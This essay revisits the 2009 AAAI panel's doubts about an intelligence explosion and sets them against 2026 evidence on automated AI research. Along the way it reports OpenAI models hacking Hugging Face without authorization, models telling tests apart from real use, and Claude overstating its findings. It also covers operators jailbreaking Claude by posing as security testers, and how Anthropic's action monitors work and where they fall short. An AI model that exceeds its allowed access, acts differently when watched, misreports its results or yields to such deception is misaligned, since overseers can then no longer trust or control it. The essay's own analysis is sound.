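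None of the members' published reasons has much bearing on how dangerous an intelligence explosion would be if one happened. Slow progress toward a dangerous technology gives people more time to prepare, which is very valuable, but it does not make the technology itself safer.

The AAAI panel's reasons would support a narrower conclusion quite well. In 2016 the first study panel of AI100, which included five former members of the AAAI panel, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". As quoted in Horvitz's slides, the 2016 panel added that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to in the near future. That reason is much like the lack of self-improving projects in 2009, but the word "imminent" limits the 2016 conclusion to the period for which current projects are good evidence.

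### Could an explosion be impossible?

The panel did not publish an argument that an intelligence explosion could never happen, but readers of Fortnow's blog tried to make one. Such an argument would make the timing irrelevant.

One reader argued that because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, a machine A that can design machine B can also simulate B step by step. The reader concluded that A could already do whatever B can do, so B cannot be more intelligent than A. If the argument worked, it would refute Good's third step.

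The same reader saw the flaw, which is that simulation takes time. A person counting one number per second needs about 32 years to reach a billion, while a computer can do it in moments. The person could "in principle" do what the computer does, but not in time for anyone who needs the answer today. The proof covers only what machines could do with unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't address Good's argument, which is about what they could do soon enough to matter.

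Another reader pointed out that people are not very good at improving human behavior and asked why machines should be better at improving machine behavior. This objection is closer to the experience of working AI researchers. A program could change a copy of itself, test the copy and throw it away if the change failed, which people cannot do with their brains. That makes improvement easier to attempt, but it does not show that the improvements would be large or that each one would make the next easier to find, so the objection is still a reason to doubt a runaway process.

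### A scenario without a mechanism

The members had a better defense than their remarks on slow progress. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but he did not explain how to build the first machine, what it would change in its successor, or how much each change would gain, so an AI researcher has almost nothing to test. By contrast, the biologists of 1975 could point to particular microbes and experiments. Experts in any field hear more frightening scenarios than they could ever refute, and they can fairly ask the people who propose one to describe it well enough for others to look for mistakes.

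Horvitz also told NPR he doubted that a program like the virtual receptionist he was developing could ever lead to something that takes over the world. He compared this to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. The comparison counters a common fear that ordinary software will somehow turn into a superintelligence as it gets more capable. A program that greets visitors has no tendency to redesign itself, and it would not develop one by getting better at greeting them.

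The analogy of a kite evolving into a 747 works less well against Good, who did not expect anything to evolve on its own. People got from kites to the 747 by designing a series of better aircraft, and Good wanted to know what would happen once machines could do the designing.

Because the mechanism is missing, the members did not have to refute the scenario, and "some panelists" had good reason to request a clearer definition and more technical work. The missing mechanism is a weaker reason to tell the public that the likelihood is low, because if nobody has described a process well enough to evaluate it, the natural conclusion is that nobody knows how likely it is.

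The members could reply that most technologies people imagine without knowing how to build them do not arrive soon. That is a fair reason to give an explosion a low probability over ten or twenty years, but it is less useful for judging the next century, particularly for a claim as broad as Good's. Somebody is more likely to find a cheap way to desalinate seawater than any particular method is to succeed, and a person can reasonably expect it to happen without knowing which method will work.

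Physics has a famous example of this kind of dismissal going wrong. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on Ernest Rutherford, who confidently asserted that nobody would ever find a feasible way to extract atomic energy. Nobody had a mechanism when Rutherford spoke, but less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong in this way, but not how often they are, because people retell striking failures like this one and rarely retell the cases in which a confident expert was right.

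### McAllester and Horvitz

McAllester did not share his group's comfort. Within a week of the New York Times article, he talked about the singularity with Fortnow, who summarized the conversation on his blog. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he said it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

He expected two milestones. The first, "operational sentience", would arrive when people could easily converse with computers. They would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself.

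McAllester thought that reaching human-level AI would require a chain reaction of self-improvement. Chalmers, like most people who discuss an intelligence explosion, expected human-level AI to come first and set off the chain reaction. On McAllester's view, a machine might start to improve itself while it was still worse than people at many things, so it would be little comfort that human-level AI looked distant.

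A reader of the interim report later emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress in "sharing the rationale" for scientists' comfort. McAllester replied that "many people" had supported the wording, but he did not give a rationale. He himself thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades, and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." The reader posted the reply online in 2011, with permission.

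The email partly supports the interim report, since McAllester confirmed that the skeptical wording had wide support. It also shows that he disagreed about how likely the chain reaction was. He did not call it dangerous, either in the email or in Fortnow's summary, and he was evidently looking forward to it. These two statements are not enough to show that he shared the risk advocates' concerns.

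It is still strange that a researcher who considered the singularity certain chaired a group that wanted to tell the public it was unlikely. The two positions are compatible if the group meant that an explosion was unlikely soon. But Horvitz and Selman left out the word "soon", so their readers would probably not guess that the group's chair considered the singularity certain.

After Horvitz made the kite comparison, the NPR interviewer asked whether he thought the singularity was ridiculous. "Well, no," Horvitz said, adding that there had been a mix of views and that he had "mixed feelings" himself.

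In his 2016 slides, Horvitz summarized the panel's longer-term findings without using the word "skepticism". He listed "differences on concerns" about the rise of superintelligence, a need to study how to specify and control the behavior of AI systems, and the "relevance of containment". Containment means keeping a system where it cannot affect the outside world, much as in the high-security laboratory that The New York Times mentioned in 2009. People have little reason to consider containment unless they think a system might get out of control.

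"Overall skepticism" and "differences" can both be accurate if most of the 25 people doubted an explosion and a few did not. But a reader in 2009 would have concluded that the experts were comfortable, while someone who saw the slides in 2016 would have learned that they disagreed. Horvitz was summarizing from memory or notes seven years later, when many AI researchers had become more interested in the risks, and this may have affected what he emphasized. His remarks on NPR are better evidence that the views were mixed from early on, because he made them by 2011, before most of that change.

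### How much skepticism?

The phrase "overall skepticism" doesn't give a probability, and it can hide large differences among the members. Suppose, for illustration, that Horvitz had asked each of the 25 members for the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100, and that 20 had said 1 percent and five had said 20 percent. The median (the middle answer) would be 1 percent, while the mean would be (20 × 1 + 5 × 20) / 25, or 4.8 percent.

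All 25 of these imaginary members think an explosion probably will not happen, so a chair could truthfully report overall skepticism. That report would be equally true if everyone had said 1 percent or everyone had said 30 percent, yet people would prepare very differently for a 1 percent chance of catastrophe than for a 30 percent chance. The median also does not reflect how high the minority's estimates are. It would still be 1 percent if the five had said 90 percent, though the mean would then be 18.8 percent.

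A survey at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (human-level AI), did collect numerical forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the organizers asked participants when AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The median participant gave a 10 percent chance by 2020, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Participants did not think money was the main obstacle. When asked to imagine $100 billion in funding (or $1 billion, in some copies with a typo), they moved their dates by only a few years.

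People who go to a conference on human-level AI are probably more hopeful about it than most AI researchers, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate the panel's views. Using the same method to get three dates from each of the panel's 25 members would have shown how much they disagreed, and whether the skeptics were thinking of the next 20 years or the next 1,000.

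## The research it asked for, and what has been learned since

Horvitz and Selman called for two kinds of research in the same passage that reported the panel's doubts. They asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion", with its variants sorted into classes, and for work on verifying the behavior of complex systems. Economists and AI researchers have since made real progress on the definition. Progress has been harder in verification, which was already an old subject when the panel met, because the AI systems that companies now build are very unlike the ones its pioneers had in mind.

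### Defining an intelligence explosion

People who work on AI now often talk about "recursive self-improvement", but the term has not made the discussion much clearer because people define it differently. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes several definitions in its note *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). Some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. Others require feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, or an AI that improves itself without people. On the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement is as old as toolmaking, since people have always used tools to make better tools.

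Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoided the term for technical purposes and defined several things separately:

- *R&D automatability*: AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration*: AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or computing power for training.
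- *Intelligence explosion*: AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

Machines could do all AI research and still make slower progress every year if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues raised this objection to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The same objection applies to the interim report's definition, which is close to automatability and does not involve speed.

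The definition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) deals more directly with the shrinking gains in Good's argument. A "recursive gain" occurs when a system helps build a successor that can then achieve a similar improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems.

Researchers have also divided intelligence explosions into classes, roughly as the panelists suggested. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguished three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or helps to produce more chips. A software explosion has attracted the most attention because it needs no new factories. A company could in principle go through one on the chips it already owns, before most outsiders knew about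 it.

### A simple growth model

The simplest mathematical model of a software explosion has only one unknown. Let *S* be the amount of useful work a laboratory's AI software gets from a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI systems do all the research. If *S* doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips, so the research done each month is proportional to *S*.

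Let *R* be all the research done so far, and suppose that every doubling of *R* produces *r* doublings of *S*. Then:

1. *S* is proportional to *R*^*r*, so *R* is proportional to *S*^(1/*r*).
2. *R* grows by an amount proportional to *S* each month, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to *S*/*R*, or *S*^(1 − 1/*r*).
3. The percentage growth rate of *S* is *r* times that of *R*, so it is also proportional to *S*^(1 − 1/*r*).

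Whether progress speeds up depends on the sign of that exponent, which is positive if *r* is above 1 and negative if *r* is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of *S* takes if the first takes 12.

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | About 40 months |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 1,023 years |

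The time each doubling of *S* takes depends on how fast the required research grows relative to the number of AI researchers, which doubles each time. With *r* = 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much research as the one before, so it takes 0.71 times as long. With *r* = 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

When *r* = 2, the doubling times add up to about 41 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the model implies that *S* would then be infinite. Nobody expects that, and the sensible reading is that growth would be very fast until something outside the model stopped it. Ten doublings multiply *S* by about 1,000, so growth could change a great deal even if it stopped there.

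It would be hard to tell early on which kind of process was under way. If *r* is 1.2, the first three doublings take about 32 months, and an explosion follows. If *r* is 0.9, they take about 39 months, and progress then gradually slows. Measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to hide a seven-month difference over three years.

### Computing power and experiments

The growth model leaves out many things, and experiments are probably the most important. AI researchers find out whether an idea works by training systems with it, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into experiments rather than the final training of its products. If a laboratory doubled its number of AI researchers without adding chips, the main result might be a longer wait for chips.

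Suppose that, because of that queue, each doubling of *S* lets the laboratory do only 50 percent more research per month. With *r* = 2, the doublings take 12, 11.3 and 10.7 months. Progress still accelerates, but the doubling times add up to more than 17 years instead of 41 months. With *r* = 1, the doublings take 12, 16 and 21 months, and there is no explosion.

It is unclear how bad the queue would be. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labor can substitute for experimental computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Cleverer researchers may get more out of each experiment, but they may also think of experiments that need more chips.

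A related worry is that better algorithms may not help much without bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is stuck at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. There is some evidence that past algorithmic progress depended on computing power in this way, since it was faster for large systems than for small ones. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that don't need bigger computers.

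AI may also be good at only part of the job. If training a system has two steps that each take an hour of computing, and AI researchers make one step 100 times faster, the total falls from 2 hours to 1.01 hours. Further progress on that step can't bring the total below one hour. Cunningham and colleagues call this real but temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Data could be another bottleneck, and some improvements have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its use.

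Other omissions make the growth model too pessimistic. It holds the number of chips constant, but companies with better AI earn more money and buy more chips. It also treats better researchers essentially as more researchers, although a system that is twice as good may be more useful than two copies of the old one, particularly if it has ideas the old one would never have had.

### Estimates of the feedback

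Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that fully automating AI research could set off a software explosion. They estimated *r* from the history of software. For example, if a type of program's efficiency tripled while the total research behind it doubled, *r* would be about 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as finding that software progress does not sustain its own acceleration when only people do the research. An explosion therefore depends on AI feeding back into the research, as in the growth model.

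Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guessed that a software explosion had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. They counted only progress from software but compared it with recent progress from software and chips together, so further growth in computing power would add to that progress.

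The probabilities are honest guesses based on weak data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill complained that previous work had used flawed data and models. They thought this was the main reason experts disagreed so much, and they wanted somebody to run experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues used newer data and tried to avoid assuming that AI already does all the research. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, a system from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their calculation runs roughly as follows:

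1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, mainly staff and chips. The return to research, which corresponds to *r*, is therefore about 1.
2. With a return of 1, doubling the efficiency of algorithms must also double research effort, or progress will slow down.
3. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.
4. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent.
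5. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the index rose by 16 points. That is about 9 percent a point.

Conclusion: the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

On these figures, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about 48 percent. If nothing else grew, successive doublings would take 12, 16 and 22 months, much like those at the laboratory with the queue for its chips. To reach the 15 percent threshold, researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

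Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from asking engineers how much the AI helps them. Technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. A 2025 experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower. This evidence suggests that the real feedback was weaker than 9 percent.

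But the threshold is very uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which the efficiency of AI algorithms grows tenfold each year across all stages of development. With that number in step 1, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent a point, so the 9 percent figure would be high enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. But another estimate for all the stages together is 3.5 times a year, which would keep the threshold at about 13 percent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right, and the companies have not published the figures on recent training that would help settle this.

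The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the feedback was apparently growing. If AI systems contributed almost nothing to research at the start and a great deal at the end, the latest point was worth more than the average one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR also thought that no proposed bottleneck had overwhelming evidence behind it, and that a long, rapid acceleration remained possible.

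### How much research AI already does

In 2009, some of the panel's members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen because no existing project could lead to systems that improve themselves. By 2026 that reason no longer applied, because AI companies were openly trying to automate their own research and Anthropic had started to publish figures on its progress.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explained the six-level scale behind this figure in *AI is now building AI*. At the "collaborates" level, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the top level, it works with no person involved. More than 90 percent of the work was at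 the "collaborates" level or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at the top level.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to judge how much that product had done. This is a practical way to go through 15,000 tasks, but an outsider would want to check a sample of them.

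The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Even if those tasks used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now take none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), assuming everything else takes as long as before. To double the speed this way, AI would have to remove half of the work. In reality, the tasks on which Claude only collaborates probably go faster too, while the ones it leads still take some time, so the figure is consistent with either a large or a small speedup.

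Other evidence from inside the company suggests that AI systems are becoming more useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published research. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and 15 months later they did too well for the test to be informative. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the same report also compares AI and human decisions about what to do next in research, and an Anthropic model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. Choosing what to try next is closer to the judgment that people expect to be the last bottleneck, but the comparison covers only single decisions, and a research program consists of a long series of them.

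METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a staff survey too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It also thought the argument missed the possibility that research might speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. The growth model omits this possibility too, since it starts from full automation.

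### Robots that obey rules

The panel also looked at earlier attempts to set out principles for how autonomous and semiautonomous machines should behave. Horvitz and Selman remarked that readers of Isaac Asimov could see some of this research as a formal study of controls like his Laws of Robotics. They named no papers, but they were probably thinking of a 1994 paper by panel member Oren Etzioni and his colleague Daniel Weld, and a 2000 paper by another panel member, Diana Spears, who then published as Diana Gordon.

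Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", asked what it would take to build this law into a real program. They asked how to define harm precisely, how an agent could avoid it with a feasible amount of computation, what the agent should do when its goals conflicted with avoiding harm, and when it should prevent people from harming themselves.

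Their technical proposal was for planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner has a written description of each action, including what must be true before the action and what will be true after it. If somebody asks it to free up disk space, it looks for actions with that effect. Deleting the owner's only copy of a thesis is one of them, and the planner has no basis for choosing a different one.

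Weld and Etzioni let the owner add two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent's actions must never make false, for example that all files without backups still exist. Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks the action's listed effects against the constraint. If they clash, it must either change the plan so that the harmful effect cannot occur or drop the action. A weaker "restore" constraint lets the agent disturb the condition while it works but requires it to put things back afterwards. For example, if the agent unpacks a compressed file to read it, it must then compress the file again.

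These constraints cover only the agent's own actions. If the owner deletes the thesis, the agent has not broken a "dont-disturb" constraint and has no duty to intervene. The proposal is therefore closer to the first half of Asimov's law than to the inaction clause, which would have required the agent to watch over everything its owner did.

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) applied the call to arms to agents that learn. Unlike a fixed planner, a learning agent might change after an engineer has proved it safe. Rechecking everything after each change takes time, and the agent may need to act at once.

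Gordon's agents followed plans in the form of finite-state automata, which are lists of states with rules for moving from one to another. The user specifies a property that must hold, for example that a rover never drives while its drill is in the ground. A program then checks every path through the automaton. When the agent learns, it changes some of the rules, and the program has to determine whether the property still holds.

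She saved time in two ways. Some kinds of change can never break some kinds of property, so the agent can make them without checking. Removing an arrow cannot make a forbidden square reachable for the rover, but adding one can. For riskier changes, she developed methods that recheck only what the change could have affected. If the property fails, the agent repairs its plan.

She also wanted to verify properties of several agents acting together, which is much harder. Ten agents with ten states each have 10 billion possible combined states, and a change in one agent may matter only when the other nine are in particular states. Much verification research at the time was about making such numbers manageable.

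### From planners to large learned models

Both approaches give a guarantee, but only if the description of the agent and its world is correct. This condition is why they do not apply directly to systems such as Claude.

A planner chooses from a list of actions whose effects somebody has written down. A large language model produces text, including computer commands, using billions of numerical weights learned in training. It contains no list of actions and effects to check against a "dont-disturb" constraint. An engineer could write such a list for a few dozen commands, but an agent that can write and run its own programs is not limited to those commands.

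Gordon's method needs a set of states small enough to search, perhaps with shortcuts. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10^470 possible inputs of only 100 fragments. Training also adjusts enormous numbers of weights at once, and nobody has a rule, like the one about removing arrows, that shows which adjustments are harmless.

Weld and Etzioni's question about the meaning of harm has become more pressing too. It is easy to check that every file without a backup still exists. But people want modern agents to respect conditions such as "do not mislead the customer" or "stay within the task you were given", which nobody has written down in a form that a proof could use. Explanations of a system's reasoning may help its users, but a plausible explanation is not a proof either.

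A weaker form of Weld and Etzioni's check before each action is still in use. According to Raj, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any time in August 2026, and every action they took first went through a monitor that could block it. Weld and Etzioni's planner compared each action with an exact rule, but Anthropic's monitor judges whether an action looks dangerous, and it can mistakenly block safe actions or allow dangerous ones.

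The monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analyzed from that month. Some of these were presumably false alarms, and the total doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the monitor let through. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. In Gordon's terms, Anthropic was testing some of the paths through the automaton and had no way to search them all.

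The research that the panel recommended is now a large practical activity, but the problems it addresses remain unsolved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic spent about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety in a sample week in July 2026. Within the part that AI carried out, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing many chips.

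### Agents outside their authorized scope

In 2026, precautions at several AI laboratories failed in ways that bear on the panel's doubts about a large-scale loss of control. The best-known case involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without authorization.

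Ghaffary did not explain why the models did it. If they were trying to complete an assigned task, this is the problem Weld and Etzioni described in 1994, in which an agent pursues its goal by means its owner would never have allowed.

OpenAI lost control of these models for a time, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, because it could not correct or stop hacking that it discovered only afterward.

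The loss is harder to call "large-scale". Ghaffary named only one victim, and OpenAI could still pause training once it knew what its models had done. A computer worm that nobody can eradicate is in one respect a more complete loss of control, and the panel's members knew about worms but were still skeptical that large-scale loss of control would happen. They were most likely thinking of something much bigger, in which people could no longer switch the machines off or would suffer terribly if they did. Nothing like that had happened by October 2026.

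The incident is stronger evidence against the idea that people are likely to lose control of AI only after an intelligence explosion. The panel's comfort seems to have rested on that idea. OpenAI's models needed only to be good at breaking into computers to escape control, and they did so when, by Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, AI was not yet improving itself fast enough to sustain an acceleration.

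## The nearer-term, ethical and legal concerns

The panel's concerns in 2009 included breaking into computers, which Tambe's group covered rather than McAllester's. The members expected criminals to use AI for hacking, and they treated loss of control as a separate and more distant concern. In 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an incident that involved both. The findings of Tambe's group and of Waltz's group on ethics and law together fill more of the interim report than the skepticism about an intelligence explosion, but they got much less attention.

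### Advances or challenges

Tambe's group began with the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances as its subject and ended with "shorter-term challenges", with no dates given. IJCAI still used the original description for the July 2009 briefing, a few weeks before Horvitz and Selman published the new one, so the change came late. Horvitz's 2016 slides combine the two names, calling the group's subject "Potential Disruptive Advances Over the Short-term".

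The names describe different studies, one a forecast of advances and the other a list of challenges. People can check a forecast against what happens. A list of challenges can be useful without a forecast, because some of the problems may already exist, but nobody can say whether it was right about timing. For example, it is unclear whether the group would have counted a problem that took 15 years to appear as shorter-term.

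Horvitz and Selman called the topics "rough edges" where AI research touches society. The phrase suggests that the members saw these topics as flaws in something good, and they expected great benefits in healthcare, transportation, education and science. Horvitz went further in his 2014 memo on AI100, writing that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably continue to do more harm than the applications that worried people.

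### Privacy

The chairs saw promise in "redoubling" research on AI methods that protect people's privacy. They were thinking of services that adapt to each user. A search engine, for example, gives better results if it knows more about the person searching, so its owner is tempted to collect as much data as possible. Mitchell had come away from Asilomar worried about how much personal data companies were collecting.

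AI could help by estimating how much each extra fact would improve the service. Suppose that knowing a user's city would improve her search results by 10 points, knowing her browsing history would improve them by 12, and knowing both would improve them by 14. Once the search engine has her city, her history adds only 4 points. If she would want at least 6 points in return for her history, she should share only her city. This is one way to get both privacy and personalized services. Horvitz and Selman praised existing work that offered both, but they did not describe a particular method.

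The method has two weaknesses, since it requires the company to want less data and the user to know what her data reveals. By 2014 Horvitz was considering the second problem, and in his memo he asked how to protect people from systems that infer their health, beliefs, weaknesses and future actions. A woman who tells no one she is pregnant may still reveal it by what she buys, and choosing carefully which facts to share does not help much if a machine can infer the others.

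AI has made personal data easier to exploit, even if it has also helped protect it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who used Claude to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents, and a group of spies who used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one of the main international assessments of AI, narrowed its subject to risks from the most capable systems and left privacy to others, although the 2025 edition had covered it.

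### Handing over control

Tambe's group also wanted machines to complement the people they work with, with "fluid transitions" between automated reasoning and human control. Horvitz's memo gives China Airlines flight 006 as an example of a bad transition. In 1985, one of the Boeing 747's engines lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept compensating, which hid from the crew how unbalanced the plane had become. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control, and everybody survived.

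A better system would have alerted the crew earlier. To do that, a system needs to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Let *p* be the chance that its choice is a mistake, *L* the cost of the mistake, and *C* the cost of interrupting a person who would get it right. The system should interrupt the person whenever *pL* is greater than *C*. If a mistake costs $1,000 and an interruption costs $50, it should interrupt whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5 percent.

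This rule explains why the group linked handover to another of its topics, machines that can explain their "reasoning, goals, and uncertainties". Suppose the machine estimates its chance of error at 2 percent when the true chance is 20 percent. It will not hand the decision to a person, and its mistakes will cost an average of $200 per decision instead of the predicted $20. A person who could see the reasoning might notice that something was wrong.

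In 2009 Horvitz told New Scientist that researchers were close to creating systems so complex and opaque that "we don't understand them". Many AI systems now write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. These steps are useful to read, but the model produces them in the same way as the rest of its text, and they may not be the real reasons for the answer. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so an explanation that holds up in testing may be a poor guide to what the model does later.

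Criminals and spies have also used this kind of teamwork. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an example in which Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The transition between Claude and the operator was fluid, but Claude was bad at conveying its uncertainty. It often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

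### A virus that poses as the phone's owner

The group's last topic was deliberate misuse by "people, organizations, and hostile governments". The interim report is rather abstract about this. It describes malware that learns about individuals and organizations over a long time and then does something costly, perhaps in secret. Campbell, in New Scientist, reported a more concrete version from the July briefing:

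1. Identity thieves plant a virus on somebody's smartphone.
2. The virus silently monitors the owner's text messages, email, voice, diary and bank details.
3. It uses what it has learned to impersonate the owner, with little or no guidance from the thieves.

Spyware could already copy messages in 2009, but the third step, in which software would decide what to say, to whom and when, was new. Campbell wrote that most researchers thought they could develop such a virus, and he quoted Mitchell on organized crime: "If we could do it, they could." That is a bold claim, given researchers' disappointment with their field's progress. It is more plausible for a virus that sends the owner's sister a single text message asking for money than for one that could keep up a conversation with her.

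Even an unconvincing software impostor could be dangerous, because it is cheap to run. Suppose a human swindler spends ten hours studying each victim, values an hour at $20, and succeeds once in 100 attempts. Each success costs $20,000 in labor, so only rich people are worth targeting. If a virus can study each victim for 20 cents and succeeds equally often, each success costs $20, and almost anyone with a bank account is worth targeting.

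Horvitz and Selman wrote that "to our knowledge, such efforts have not yet occurred," but they recommended research on defenses "in advance of evidence" in security, cryptography, intrusion detection and user modeling. User modeling means teaching a computer how a particular person normally behaves. A bank with a good model of a customer might notice if the customer suddenly wrote in a different style or sent money at odd hours. But a thief could use the same kind of model to imitate the customer's normal behavior.

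The panel members sensibly recommended defenses before there was a crime to investigate. They had a plausible mechanism, knew who might want to use it, and believed they could build it themselves. They had none of these for an intelligence explosion, which is a fair reason for treating the two risks differently.

### Criminal and state misuse since 2009

Horvitz returned to the subject in 2014, calling it "criminal AI". He described malware, then still hypothetical, that would follow people across several devices and services and run experiments to improve its skills.

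By 2025 there were documented cases of people using AI in cyberattacks. In September of that year Anthropic detected an espionage campaign whose operators were using Claude, and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, when to use stolen passwords, and what data to take.

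The operators first had to deceive Claude, because Anthropic had trained it to refuse such work. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defenses, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The panel had described the reverse, in which software poses as a person to fool people.

The closest match to the phone virus is a case in Anthropic's 2026 report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates to 10 September. Anthropic linked the group responsible to Russian state espionage. The group tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to offer guests malware for their phones and computers. It also took over WhatsApp accounts, turned off read receipts so the owners would not notice, and copied their conversations in bulk. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. AI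 agents tested the group's malware against security products and rewrote it until the products could not detect it.

The spying in the panel's scenario has happened, with AI carrying out much of it. However, Anthropic did not report that this group's software wrote messages in its victims' names without guidance, so the case is not an example of the autonomous impersonation. In 2009, The New York Times had asked what a criminal could do with synthetic speech that passed for a human voice. Criminals now use AI to pose as other people. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, fraudsters increasingly use deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI.

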